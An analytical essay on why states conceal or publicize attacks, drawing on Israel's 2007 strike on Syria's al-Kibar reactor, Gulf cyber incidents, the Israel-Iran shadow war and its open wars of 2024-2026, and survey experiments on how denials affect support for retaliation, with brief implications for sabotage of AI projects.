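Khrushchev publicized the U-2 flight, but Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, played down the Israeli airstrike that destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor in his country in September 2007. His government claimed that its air defenses had driven the planes away, and later said that the planes had hit an empty building. It never retaliated. Israel had hoped for this reaction and kept quiet to encourage it.

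### The reactor at al-Kibar

Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, reconstructed the affair from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. In March 2007, agents of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. They copied about three dozen photographs from his computer, some showing North Korean workers inside a building near the Euphrates. The building held a plutonium reactor of a type that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* puts the reactor's alleged capacity at enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert decided to destroy the reactor before it started operating, because bombing it later could contaminate the river.

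Olmert first wanted the United States to strike the building, and in Washington that June he argued that an American attack would also warn Iran. The CIA agreed that the building was a reactor, but it had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so it had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program. After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, President George W. Bush felt he couldn't justify an attack on that basis. Condoleezza Rice, his secretary of state, feared a war with both Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Israel had fought the year before.

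In July, Bush told Olmert that he preferred a public, diplomatic route. An envoy would give Assad an ultimatum, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would oversee the reactor's dismantling. Olmert objected that Syria would stall until the reactor was running. According to Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018), he told Bush that Israel would know how to act alone. Elliott Abrams, one of Bush's advisers, later asked what would have stopped Assad from putting a kindergarten next to the reactor once he knew he had been caught.

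The Israeli army, the Mossad and the foreign ministry all favored a small strike that would attract little attention. Assad had not reported the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so he could not complain about losing it without admitting he had broken his obligations. Psychologists who had profiled him for the army thought he might not retaliate if Israel avoided cornering him by claiming the attack. Israeli officials said this silence would leave him a "zone of denial". They also noted that he had stayed out of the 2006 war, and that few people would see an explosion in the desert.

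The Israeli army assumed that Assad would fire missiles at large Israeli cities, according to Israel Hayom, and the cabinet resolution ordering the strike mentioned the possibility of war. Just before one in the morning on September 6, eight aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the Syrian reactor. At least ten workers died, and perhaps as many as three dozen.

### Syria's denials

The next day, Syria's state news agency announced that Israeli planes had entered the country and dropped munitions in an empty area, causing no damage. Syria openly named Israel and concealed only what the planes had hit. Three weeks later, Assad told the BBC that the target was an unused military building, while his ambassador to the United Nations still insisted that Israel had bombed nothing. Assad reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb".

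Syria also cleaned up the site. It refused to let IAEA inspectors in until June 2008, and then gave them one day. They found particles of man-made uranium, which Syria said had come from the Israeli bombs. The agency eventually concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

Israel helped preserve Assad's deniability. It briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked them to make no public statements, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. In Washington, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role. Rice, who was trying to save nuclear talks with North Korea, argued for staying quiet, as Israel had asked, and won. Her silence protected the talks and also made it easier for Assad not to retaliate.

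The secret lasted about seven months. Details leaked, members of Congress complained that nobody had briefed them, and the danger of Syrian retaliation seemed to fade, so Olmert let Bush inform some legislators. On April 24, 2008, the CIA gave an extensive briefing with a 12-minute video, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Airstrike on Syria’s Reactor*. Assad still did not retaliate. He had begun indirect peace talks with Israel two months earlier and continued them until December, when Syria withdrew over Israel's war in Gaza.

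Israel did not acknowledge its 2007 strike on Syria until March 2018. By then Syria had been in civil war for seven years, so the admission is weak evidence of how Assad would have responded if Israel had claimed the strike at the time.

Foreign governments barely criticized Israel for bombing Syria's reactor, even after the CIA released its video. The Arms Control Association contrasts this with the outcry in 1981, when Israel openly destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Silence about the strike on Syria may have spared Israel some condemnation. But Syria, unlike Iraq, had not declared its reactor to inspectors, which gave other governments another reason not to object.

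### What the evidence establishes about motive

Israel's motive for secrecy is fairly well documented. According to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, Bush wrote in his memoir that he suggested revealing the operation and Olmert refused. Olmert wanted "total secrecy" because he feared that anything less might force Assad to retaliate. Memoirs can be self-serving, and according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Cheney's implicitly criticizes everyone else at the key White House meeting. But Bush's account of Olmert's reasons agrees with what Israeli officials told Makovsky and with Ynet's description of the planning.

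Assad's motive is much less certain, because Makovsky reports only what Israelis and Americans inferred about it. They had some reason to think their psychological approach had worked. Andrew Tabler, a Syria expert who was in Damascus at the time, said people there believed the regime and did not think Israel had destroyed a reactor. If so, Assad faced little domestic pressure to retaliate. But he might have resisted it anyway, since he had avoided fighting Israel a year earlier.

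The CIA's disclosure comes closest to testing whether deniability kept Assad from retaliating. It destroyed much of his deniability, and he still did nothing. Perhaps the denial mattered only in the first weeks, when he might have felt compelled to act, or perhaps he never intended to fight. Israel's continued silence may also have helped. Israel's planners correctly predicted Assad's restraint, but the outcome can't show that their explanation for it was right.

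### Reasons to stay silent

Carson's theory emphasizes the wish to avoid pressure to retaliate. In the case of the reactor, another motive was to hide a forbidden program. Baram (2021), in *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?*, describes other motives. A government that pretends not to have noticed an intruder can study the intruder's methods and feed it false information. It may also want to deny the attacker any glory and avoid frightening its own people. Sukin and Hedgecock add that by proving who was responsible, a victim may draw attention to weaknesses it has not yet fixed or reveal how it detects intruders. Governments and companies may also fear losing prestige, and companies may worry about how investors will react.

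A government that can't hide the damage can still hide its cause. Sommer and Baram point out in *The Blame Game* that a state could blame even a nationwide blackout on a technical failure. Outsiders may then struggle to tell whether the government is lying, mistaken or right. In August 2017, the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The navy found no evidence of a cyberattack, but some experts suspected one, mostly because the collision was the fourth such accident in the western Pacific that year. Baram treats the case as a possible cover-up, though poor training could also explain the accidents.

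Some states say nothing about an attack because they don't know they were attacked, as Iran apparently didn't during much of the Stuxnet operation. States can be equally silent in public for other reasons, but each reason should leave different evidence.

| Reason for silence | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Avoiding pressure to retaliate | Internal papers about hawks or public anger; private protests to the attacker; disclosure once the danger of war has passed |
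| Hiding a forbidden program | Removal of debris; refusal of inspections; similar secrecy about ordinary accidents at the site |
| Protecting prestige or investors | Publicity for attacks that failed but not for those that succeeded; disclosure delayed until after an election or a round of fundraising |
| Concealing what defenders know | An intruder's access left open under observation; disclosure soon after the defenders close it |
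| Ignorance | Engineers' reports that blame parts or colleagues; replacement of working equipment; no search for a saboteur |

Syria certainly knew that al-Kibar had been attacked, and its clean-up of the site strongly suggests that it was hiding a forbidden program. Syria kept denying that it had built a reactor long after any pressure to avenge the strike had faded, so fear of that pressure can't fully explain its denials. That fear may still help explain why Assad did not respond in the first weeks.

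Comparing attacks would be more informative than studying any single case. Ynet notes that Israel attacked targets in Syria repeatedly in the decade after it bombed the reactor. If Assad was just as restrained about strikes on ordinary military sites, Syria's weakness explains his restraint better than the reactor's illegality does. For a suspected cyberattack, the most useful records would be the engineers' maintenance logs and the dates when security staff first took an interest.

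### Answering an attack that everyone knows about

Abramson and Baram (2024) studied how authoritarian governments in the Gulf save face after a cyber intrusion becomes public. The region had suffered several conspicuous attacks, including Shamoon, which deleted data at the oil company Saudi Aramco and the gas company RasGas in 2012. Chatham House identifies Iran as the main state-sponsored cyber threat in the region.

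The two researchers took the dates on which intrusions came to light and searched for Arabic terms such as "hacking" and "electronic attack". They then analyzed the official language using theories of crisis communication, which describe how people and organizations repair a damaged image. They found three kinds of response:

- **Diminishing:** The government plays down the intrusion.
- **Self-complimenting:** It praises itself.
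- **Accusing:** It blames somebody else.

When intruders leaked or forged information, governments had to respond to the information as well as the break-in. A company whose stolen files appeared online would have the same problem, because playing down the break-in would not answer questions about what the files said.

In May 2017, hackers put false statements by Qatar's emir on the website of the state news agency, and media in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) immediately used them against Qatar. If Qatar had said nothing, it would have seemed to confirm them. Its interior ministry investigated publicly and accused a government of involvement. According to the Arab Center Washington DC, the ministry's evidence included two internet addresses in the UAE that had loaded the page repeatedly, as if to check that the hack had worked. This is suggestive, but loading a page is weak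 evidence of having altered it. The UAE denied responsibility.

Abramson and Baram suggest that such rhetoric helps keep cyber conflict contained, but they did not study its effects. A government that plays down an attack may do so because it has already decided not to retaliate. Their sample excludes democracies, where opposition politicians and a free press could challenge an official account. It also contains no incidents from the UAE, because none met their criteria.

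Outside the Gulf, Singapore announced in July 2018 that intruders had stolen 1.5 million medical records, including the prime minister's. The head of its cybersecurity agency called the attack deliberate and well planned and ruled out casual hackers and criminal gangs. He said operational security prevented him from revealing more. Baram and Sommer (2019) think Singapore also wanted to avoid escalation and protect an important relationship, which Baram identifies as the one with China. Some experts suspected China of the attack. Either motive could explain why Singapore refused to name a culprit, and it isn't clear from its public statements which mattered more.

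Singapore admitted the theft without naming the thief. The admission spared it the embarrassment of having someone else reveal the theft, and withholding the name avoided creating a public demand to punish a particular country. Governments that want to limit a conflict can take this approach instead of choosing between complete secrecy and a confrontation.

### Reasons to publicize an attack

Other victims want to confront the attacker, or at least want help doing so. On September 6, 2021, three weeks before a federal election, Germany accused Russian military intelligence of trying to steal politicians' passwords. FireEye, a private security company, had already exposed the campaign in April, so Germany could no longer hide it, but it could still have declined to name Russia. Baram thinks Germany named Russia to show competence, alert voters and help set rules for acceptable behavior in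 cyberspace. By the end of the month, the European Union had publicly warned Russia.

The United States did something similar after Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee in 2016. It publicly blamed Russia in October, and in December it imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies and expelled 35 diplomats. A government would find it hard to justify public sanctions, or persuade allies to join them, over an attack it refused to discuss.

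Publicity can also help a government at home. Baram lists internal politics among the reasons for disclosure, along with winning support from allies and responding to leaks. A security agency can cite a successful foreign attack to argue for a larger budget, and a politician who already favors a harder line can cite it to argue for one. A government with such motives may exaggerate an attack that a government afraid of escalation might play down. An attacker that relies on the victim's silence therefore needs to know which kind of government it has attacked.

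### When a company and its government disagree

Silence about al-Kibar suited Assad partly because the reactor was undeclared and few Syrian officials knew it existed. Most large AI projects are legal, and their owners advertise them to customers and investors, so a government would have no forbidden program to hide if a rival wrecked one. This could change if states agreed to limit AI development. A country breaking the limits might then blame an accidental fire for the destruction of a hidden data center, to avoid admitting the violation.

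Sabotage of an AI project would also have two victims with different interests, the company and its government. If a foreign government spoiled a training run, the company might want to keep quiet, because customers may stop trusting its models and investors may ask why its security was so poor. Its own government might want to publicize the attack so it can restrict chip exports to the attacker or persuade allies to impose sanctions.

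The company could just as easily want to disclose sabotage while the government wants to hide it. If the model is late, executives may find it less embarrassing to blame sabotage than bad engineering, and the claim could strengthen a request for public money or protection. The government may prefer silence because it fears a confrontation with a nuclear power or is in trade negotiations. If it can't verify the company's claim, it may also worry about being drawn into a dispute over an ordinary fault.

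The government and the company may not share what they know with each other. An intelligence service that learns of the sabotage from a source inside the rival government can warn the company, which may save months of wasted work. But if the engineers suddenly take precautions, they could alert the rival and endanger the source. If the service says nothing, outsiders can't tell that the government is deliberately staying silent while the company doesn't know about the sabotage. A company that later learns its government knew may be much less willing to cooperate.

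Neither the government nor the attacked company can be sure of controlling what the other says. FireEye made it impossible for Germany to stay silent, even though FireEye was not a victim itself, and an AI company would know far more about an attack on its own systems. A government could classify the evidence, but the company might be legally required to disclose its losses, and its staff could talk. Olmert's psychologists had to predict how one ruler with a controlled press would react. An attacker hoping for a similar zone of denial around an AI project would have to predict how both the company's executives and its government would react, and one of them might benefit from making the attack public.

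## Israel and Iran, from hidden sabotage to open war

Israel kept quiet about its strike on the Syrian reactor so that Assad would feel less pressure to retaliate. It took the same approach to Iran's nuclear program for well over a decade. Scientists died and equipment exploded, Israel seldom commented, and Iran usually retaliated in ways it could deny. That pattern ended in April 2024, when Iran openly fired missiles and drones at Israel. Open wars followed in June 2025 and February 2026, and the second had not ended by early December 2026.

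The table lists the main attacks that Israel carried out or that officials and journalists attributed to it.

| Attack | Israel's position | Iran's description | Iran's response | Deniable response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killings of four people linked to the nuclear program, 2010–2012 | Silence and hints | Murder by Israel and the United States | Bombings of Israeli diplomats and tourists, 2012 | Yes |
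| Attacks on ships, 2019–2021 | Mostly silence | Little at first, later terrorism | Attacks on Israeli-linked ships | Yes |
| Natanz fire, July 2020 | Silence and hints | An "incident", later sabotage | New underground building | No |
| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | Silence | Israeli terrorism | Enrichment to 20%, fewer inspections | No |
| Natanz blackout, April 2021 | Silence, with leaks | Nuclear terrorism by Israel | Enrichment to 60%; a ship attack | Enrichment no, ship yes |
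| Damascus strike, April 1, 2024 | Silence | An attack on Iranian territory | More than 300 drones and missiles | No |
| Isfahan strike, April 19, 2024 | Silence | A few small drones | None | – |
| Killing of Ismail Haniyeh, July 2024 | Silence until December | Israeli terrorism | About 200 missiles on October 1, after further killings | No |
| Airstrikes of October 26, 2024 | Acknowledged | An attack with limited damage | None before June 2025 | – |
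| June 2025 war | Acknowledged | A declaration of war | Missiles and drones; an end to most inspections | No |
| War from February 28, 2026 | Acknowledged, with the United States | An unlawful war | Attacks across the region | Mostly no |

### Killings, fires and ships

In January 2010, a bomb on a motorcycle killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physics professor, outside his home in Tehran. Over the next two years, attackers killed two more scientists and an official from Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. They also wounded Fereydoon Abbasi, who later ran Iran's atomic energy organization and died in an Israeli airstrike in 2025. After the last of these killings, in January 2012, the United States denied any role, while Israel's military spokesman wrote that he didn't know who was responsible but wouldn't shed a tear.

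The killings took place on busy streets, and Iran did nothing to hide them and immediately blamed Israel, so this was never the tacit collusion that Carson described. But because Israel stayed silent, Iran had no official admission to answer, and it responded with deniable attacks of its own. In February 2012, bombs in India and Georgia targeted Israeli embassy staff. That July, a bomb in Bulgaria killed five Israeli tourists and their bus driver. Iran denied involvement, but *The Wars After the War*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the Bulgarian bombing as retaliation by Iran and Hezbollah for the scientists' deaths.

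The killings then stopped for eight years. During that time, the United States and other powers negotiated the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment. In January 2018, Mossad agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed it on television three months later, and President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement the following week. Iran began exceeding the agreed limits in 2019.

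On July 2, 2020, a fire wrecked much of a hall at Natanz where workers assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran first reported an incident at a building under construction. A day later, officials said they knew the cause but wouldn't reveal it for security reasons, and in August they called the fire sabotage. The delay spared them an immediate demand for revenge, though they may have waited because of the investigation or out of embarrassment. Israel's defense minister said only that not every incident in Iran was connected to Israel.

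Iran is not known to have responded to the fire with an attack, but it started building a replacement hall inside a mountain. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in November 2026 that the country had built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

The two countries came closest to collusion over attacks on ships. From late 2019, Israel reportedly attacked at least a dozen ships carrying mostly Iranian oil to Syria. Iran said little about it, perhaps because the shipments evaded sanctions, and the public learned of the campaign only in March 2021. By then, explosions had also begun to damage Israeli-linked ships. In July 2021 a drone killed a Briton and a Romanian aboard the tanker *Mercer Street* off Oman. Israel, Britain and the United States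 blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

### Enrichment as retaliation

Iran also responded openly by enriching uranium further. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to about 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Enrichment gets easier as the level rises, so reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

On November 27, 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel considered the father of Iran's past weapons program, on a road east of Tehran. Iran blamed Israel within hours. President Hassan Rouhani promised a response at the proper time but warned Iranians against falling into an Israeli trap. Four days after the killing, parliament passed a law ordering uranium enrichment to 20% and threatening to restrict inspections unless Iran got sanctions relief. Rouhani's government objected that the law would harm diplomacy, but it resumed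 enrichment to 20% in January 2021.

On April 11, 2021, a blackout damaged centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz. Accounts disagree on the method. Iranian officials spoke of an explosion, while CSIS lists cyberattacks on Iranian nuclear facilities among Israel's operations that year. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, its highest level yet, and Rouhani called this an answer to Israel's malice. An Israeli-linked ship was attacked near the UAE the same day, and Iran did not claim the attack.

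A government can openly claim this kind of retaliation because it kills nobody and can be reversed. It also satisfies hawks at home. But it was especially damaging to Israel, whose attack was meant to slow enrichment. After another act of sabotage in June 2021, at a centrifuge parts workshop in Karaj, Iran also stopped inspectors from replacing their cameras there for months.

Iran probably had motives besides retaliation for raising its enrichment level. Hardliners had drafted the enrichment law before Fakhrizadeh's death, and Iran was negotiating over sanctions in April 2021, so a higher level gave it useful leverage. The sabotage may have affected when Iran raised enrichment more than whether it did. The enriched uranium remained a bargaining chip long afterwards. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that a June 2026 memorandum between the two countries required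 Iran to at least dilute it.

A government that discovered sabotage of its AI project could respond similarly, by giving the project more chips and money or ending inspections it had agreed to. An attacker that prepared only for missiles or counter-sabotage would overlook this response, which could cancel much of the delay from the sabotage.

### The open exchanges of 2024

The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the war in Gaza brought Israel into conflict with most of Iran's allies. Israel also killed several officers of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, in Syria that winter. In January 2024, Iran openly fired missiles at what it called an Israeli spy base in Iraqi Kurdistan, as it had in March 2022. So Iran was already acknowledging attacks on supposed Israeli targets before it attacked Israel itself.

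On April 1, 2024, an airstrike destroyed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed seven members of the Revolutionary Guards, including two generals. Israel didn't claim the strike. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that an attack on a consulate was an attack on Iranian soil. On the night of April 13, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel and announced the attack while the drones were still in the air. It had warned neighboring countries beforehand, and its mission to the United Nations said that night that the matter could be considered closed. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of the drones and missiles.

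President Joe Biden told Netanyahu that the United States would not join a counterattack. On April 19, a small strike hit an air-defense radar near Isfahan. Israel again said nothing, and Iran's foreign minister compared the drones involved to children's toys. Both sides stopped there. The attack's deniability apparently helped end the open exchange, because Iran could pretend that hardly anything had happened.

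The attacks became harder to play down after July 31, when a bomb killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, in a government guesthouse in Tehran. Israel did not admit responsibility until December. Iran promised revenge but waited. After Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah and an Iranian general in Beirut in September, Iran fired about 200 missiles at Israel on October 1 and named all three deaths as its reasons.

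On October 26, Israel for the first time acknowledged an attack on Iran while it was under way. Its aircraft hit air defenses and missile factories but avoided the enrichment plants and oil facilities, which Biden had asked it not to attack. Iran said the damage was limited. Its leaders threatened to respond but had not done so by the following June.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and scientists. The Mossad, which for years had said almost nothing about its work in Iran, released video of its agents operating there. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israeli cities. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and Iran answered with missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving notice. A ceasefire began on June 24. CSIS's *Iran’s War Strategy* describes the exchanges of 2024 and the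 June war as limited and short, with an ending the two sides had effectively choreographed.

Iran could not easily answer the bombing of its enrichment plants by enriching more, so it reduced inspections instead. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA and then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. By February 2026, the agency could not verify whether enrichment had stopped or where the remaining stockpile was.

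The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on February 28, 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were still talking. The first strikes killed Khamenei, and Trump called for regime change. This time Iran made little effort to limit its response. It hit nine countries in less than a day, according to CSIS. CSIS's *Visualizing Iran's Escalation Strategy* (2026) puts the number at 14 after six days and says Iran hoped to make this its last war with the United States and Israel. When the United States and Israel bombed Natanz in March, Iran tried to hit Israel's nuclear research center at Dimona.

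Iran continued to deny some attacks after the war became open. In April, Kuwait accused Iran of a drone attack during a ceasefire, which the Revolutionary Guards denied (WTOP News, *Netanyahu approves talks with Lebanon after Israeli strikes imperil Iran ceasefire*, 2026). Iran also denied carrying out a drone attack in Kuwait that killed two Italian technicians in November (CBS News, *Iran accused of deadly drone attack in Kuwait*). Its foreign minister called that attack a false-flag operation and proposed a joint investigation. Iran openly claimed many other attacks on American bases in the Gulf, so it seems to have denied those that were most awkward for its relations with its neighbors.

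Iran's opponents also carried out attacks without claiming them. One damaged an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan Island just after the April ceasefire was announced, and press reports later attributed it to the UAE. Iran kept firing at Gulf states anyway. In a general war, an unclaimed attack may do little to encourage restraint.

Open fighting also allows a government to announce publicly where it will stop, which a hidden saboteur can't do. Iran fired missiles at northern Israel on June 7, 2026, in response to an Israeli strike near Beirut. *Iran halts strikes, warns over attacks on Lebanon* (Hilotin, Borbon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran declared a halt the next day but threatened a stronger response if Israel attacked Lebanon again.

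The June memorandum was supposed to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on July 8 after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. Fighting continued on and off through the autumn. In November, Trump gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might prevent another major round of fighting, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026) reported that on December 1, however, he said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and that Iranian officials said they had plans to break the American naval blockade of their ports. By December 3, the blockade had turned away 163 commercial vessels, and Iran claimed that another tanker had struck a mine in the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. TRT World's *Middle East crisis* (2026)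 reported that Iran had also threatened American-owned data centers in the region if Washington resumed its attacks.

### Why the conflict became open

Israel's operations in Iran became less secret over time. Netanyahu displayed the stolen archive in 2018 as an open boast. In June 2021, Yossi Cohen, who had just retired as head of the Mossad, described the theft on television and hinted at Israeli involvement at Natanz. In May 2022, American officials leaked that Israel had told them it killed a Revolutionary Guards colonel in Tehran. Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, wrote in December 2023 that Israel had attacked a drone base inside Iran in 2022.

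Iran's missile attack on Iraqi Kurdistan in March 2022 fits this explanation fairly well, because it came a few weeks after the strike on the drone base. But Iranian leaders had blamed Israel since 2010 and didn't need Cohen's interview to know who was responsible. Israel also hadn't claimed the strike that led to Iran's first direct attack on Israel, in April 2024. Yet its silence still seemed to help at Isfahan, less than three weeks after that strike.

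The failure of sabotage to stop the nuclear program fits June 2025 better. By then Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and Israel gave the nuclear threat as its main reason for attacking. Netanyahu defended the 2026 war similarly, claiming that Iran would otherwise already have had nuclear weapons, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israelis say they are maintaining war readiness as US-Iran talks fail* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, and inspectors had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon. The failure of sabotage explains little about 2024, when the fighting began over generals and allied militias. Blaming sabotage alone for the growth of the stockpile is also unfair, since Iran exceeded the limits in the nuclear agreement only after the United States had abandoned it.

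The October 2023 attack is the best explanation for the timing of the first open exchange, which came six months later. CSIS notes that Israel had long carried out limited and sometimes covert attacks to weaken its enemies before a future war, a policy Israel called the "campaign between the wars". After October 7, Israeli leaders concluded that deterrence had failed and they had to use force constantly to restore it. They became more willing to kill senior Iranians. Iran had to show that it could defend its officers and allies. But a regional war that had already lasted months can't explain why the October 2024 exchange stopped where it did, or why the United States joined the following June.

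Iran's weakness helps explain those later dates. Iran had relied on Hezbollah's rockets and its own missiles to deter a large attack. Israel destroyed much of Hezbollah's strength in autumn 2024 and Iranian air defenses that October, and Assad lost power in Syria in December. By June 2025, Israeli aircraft could reach Tehran with far less risk, and Hezbollah stayed out of that war. But none of this had happened by April 2024, when Hezbollah was still strong. Iran's weakness was also partly a result of the open fighting, so it better explains why the conflict grew than why it started.

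Washington's position changed at about the same time. The Obama administration preferred negotiation, and Biden refused to join a counterattack in April 2024 and discouraged strikes on nuclear sites that October. Trump joined Israel's war in June 2025 and helped start the next one in February 2026, after Netanyahu had lobbied him for a joint strike. The change in US policy coincides closely with those two wars. But the conflict between Israel and Iran first became open under Biden, who was trying to contain it, almost six years after Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement in 2018.

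The most plausible account combines these causes. The regional war made both governments willing to attack openly in 2024, and Iran's losses and Trump's support made a much larger Israeli attack possible in 2025. Iran's advancing nuclear program gave Israel a reason to use that opportunity. Leaks and boasting explain the least, although they may have made it harder for Iran to ignore later attacks.

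### Whether secrecy postponed the war

From January 2010 to April 2024, Israel apparently killed Iranian scientists and officers, wrecked nuclear equipment and attacked ships without starting an open war. Iran would probably have found some of these acts hard to ignore if Israel had announced them. Two killings in 2020 offer the best comparison. In January, the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, a leading Iranian general, and claimed responsibility the same day. Five days later, Iran openly fired missiles at American troops in Iraq. After the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed that November and no government claimed responsibility, Iran passed a law to increase uranium enrichment and restrict inspections.

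This supports the view that silence postponed open war. But Soleimani was far more famous than Fakhrizadeh, and American bases in Iraq were much easier to hit than Israel. Iran also had reason to wait in November 2020, because Trump was about to leave office and the next president might restore the nuclear agreement.

On the opposite view, secrecy only allowed tensions to build. Iran retaliated for Haniyeh's killing two months later, along with the killings of two other men, so leaving the attack unclaimed had not prevented retaliation. The attacks at Natanz also left Iran with more highly enriched uranium and deeper bunkers, which later became reasons to bomb it. Years of mild responses may also have convinced Israel that it could keep escalating. After the Damascus strike, American officials told reporters that Israel had not expected Iran to respond so strongly.

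This view has problems too. Iran might also have built bunkers and enriched more uranium if the attacks had been open, just as it reduced inspections after the open war of 2025. Israel's confidence before the Damascus strike may have come from Iran's caution since October 2023 rather than from a decade of sabotage. CSIS suggests that Iran escalated so quickly in 2026 because of what it had learned from earlier conflicts, but the examples CSIS gives are the open clashes of 2024 and 2025.

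Whether Israel acknowledges an attack doesn't predict Iran's response very well. Iran attacked openly after the Damascus strike, about which Israel stayed silent, but did not respond militarily for more than seven months after the airstrikes Israel acknowledged in October 2024. Israel acknowledged its attacks in both June 2025 and February 2026, but Iran responded very differently the second time because its leaders now faced an attempt to overthrow them. This fits Schuessler's argument that fear of escalation no longer restrains a government that sees nothing worse than losing.

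One case isn't enough to decide between the two views, partly because 14 years without open war would not be very unlikely even if secrecy had no effect. If the chance of open war had been 5% each year whether or not Israel kept quiet, there would have been a 49% chance of avoiding it for 14 years. At 10% a year, the chance would have been 23%. Distance, Hezbollah's rockets, American pressure and the 2015 agreement could all have kept the yearly risk low without secrecy.

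The acknowledged attacks were also the largest, and Israel could hardly have denied sending dozens of aircraft over Tehran, so we can't separate the effect of admitting an attack from the effect of its size. The two views are also compatible, because secrecy may have both postponed a war and made it worse when it came. We can't know whether an openly acknowledged campaign would have started a war in 2010, or how bad that war would have been.

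Records of what Iran's leaders said to one another after the 2021 blackout and the Damascus strike could show how much Israel's silence mattered to them. Those records remain secret, and the strikes of 2025 and 2026 killed many of those who took part in the discussions.

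## Survey experiments on denial and retaliation

Israel's acknowledged attacks on Iran were also its largest, so the effect of admitting an attack is hard to separate from the effect of its size. A survey experiment can separate them. Researchers write a fictional news story about an attack, vary one detail, such as whether the attacker admits it, and randomly choose which version each participant reads. If the groups differ in how much they want to retaliate, the varied detail is the likely cause.

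Participants in these experiments always learn that an attack took place, so the results apply to deniable attacks and open secrets. The experiments don't test Carson's main claim, which concerns attacks hidden from the public.

### Sunken oil tankers

Bloch and McManus ran three experiments on samples chosen to represent the American public. Participants read that warships had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, sinking two, and that independent observers thought the ships looked Iranian. Iran's foreign minister claimed responsibility in one version and denied any involvement in the other.

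Participants then rated four possible responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and a declaration of war followed by an invasion. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into an escalation score from 0 to 100. Among the 954 people they surveyed in September 2022, the score was nearly 14 points lower when Iran denied the attack. Support for an airstrike fell by 22% and support for war by 19%.

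Bloch and McManus plot support as an average on a scale from 1 to 5, so those two percentages seem to describe a fall in the average rating, not in the number of supporters. A fall from 3.2 to 2.5, for example, would be a drop of 22%, but the same change would be a drop of 32% if the scale ran from 0 to 4. The percentages therefore don't show how many people a denial would turn against an airstrike. The 14-point result also includes support for condemnation, which few governments would regard as escalation.

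In a repeat of the experiment with 477 people, the attacker was Qatar. The effect of a denial was about 50% larger, probably because Americans find a denial more plausible when it comes from a friendlier country.

In July 2023, the researchers tested 492 people, again with Iran as the attacker but with much stronger evidence. Participants read that sailors had identified the ships, that satellite images showed them coming from Iran, and that foreign intelligence and news investigations indicated that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. The effect of the denial shrank to less than a quarter of its original size, or under about 3.5 points. It was not statistically significant at the preregistered threshold, though it was at a looser one. Denial significantly reduced support for condemnation and sanctions, but not for airstrikes or war.

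The smaller sample made a weak effect harder to detect, but the estimate had also fallen sharply. A denial seems to reduce public support for force most when the published evidence is weak. If a government could show in detail how a rival had sabotaged an AI company, the rival's denial would probably have little effect.

Bloch and McManus tested only flat denials. They expect silence, or a refusal to confirm or deny, to have less effect because people may take it as an admission. Their results may therefore overstate what Israel gained from its usual silence about operations in Iran.

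### Why a denial works

The researchers tested three explanations. They expected a denial to help even when people see through it, first because the target country's reputation suffers less if it doesn't respond, and second because the attack feels less like an insult. The third explanation is doubt about who was responsible. Some people distrust the government and the media, which supply most of the evidence. Others reject the evidence because they dislike war or think well of the accused country.

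To compare these explanations, Bloch and McManus used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief or feeling. They asked participants whether they thought Iran was responsible, how much the United States would suffer if it did nothing, and how insulted they felt. In the first Iran experiment, doubt accounted for an estimated 32% of the effect of the denial, concern for reputation for 22% and insult for 10%. In the Qatar experiment, doubt accounted for 60% and reputation for 23%.

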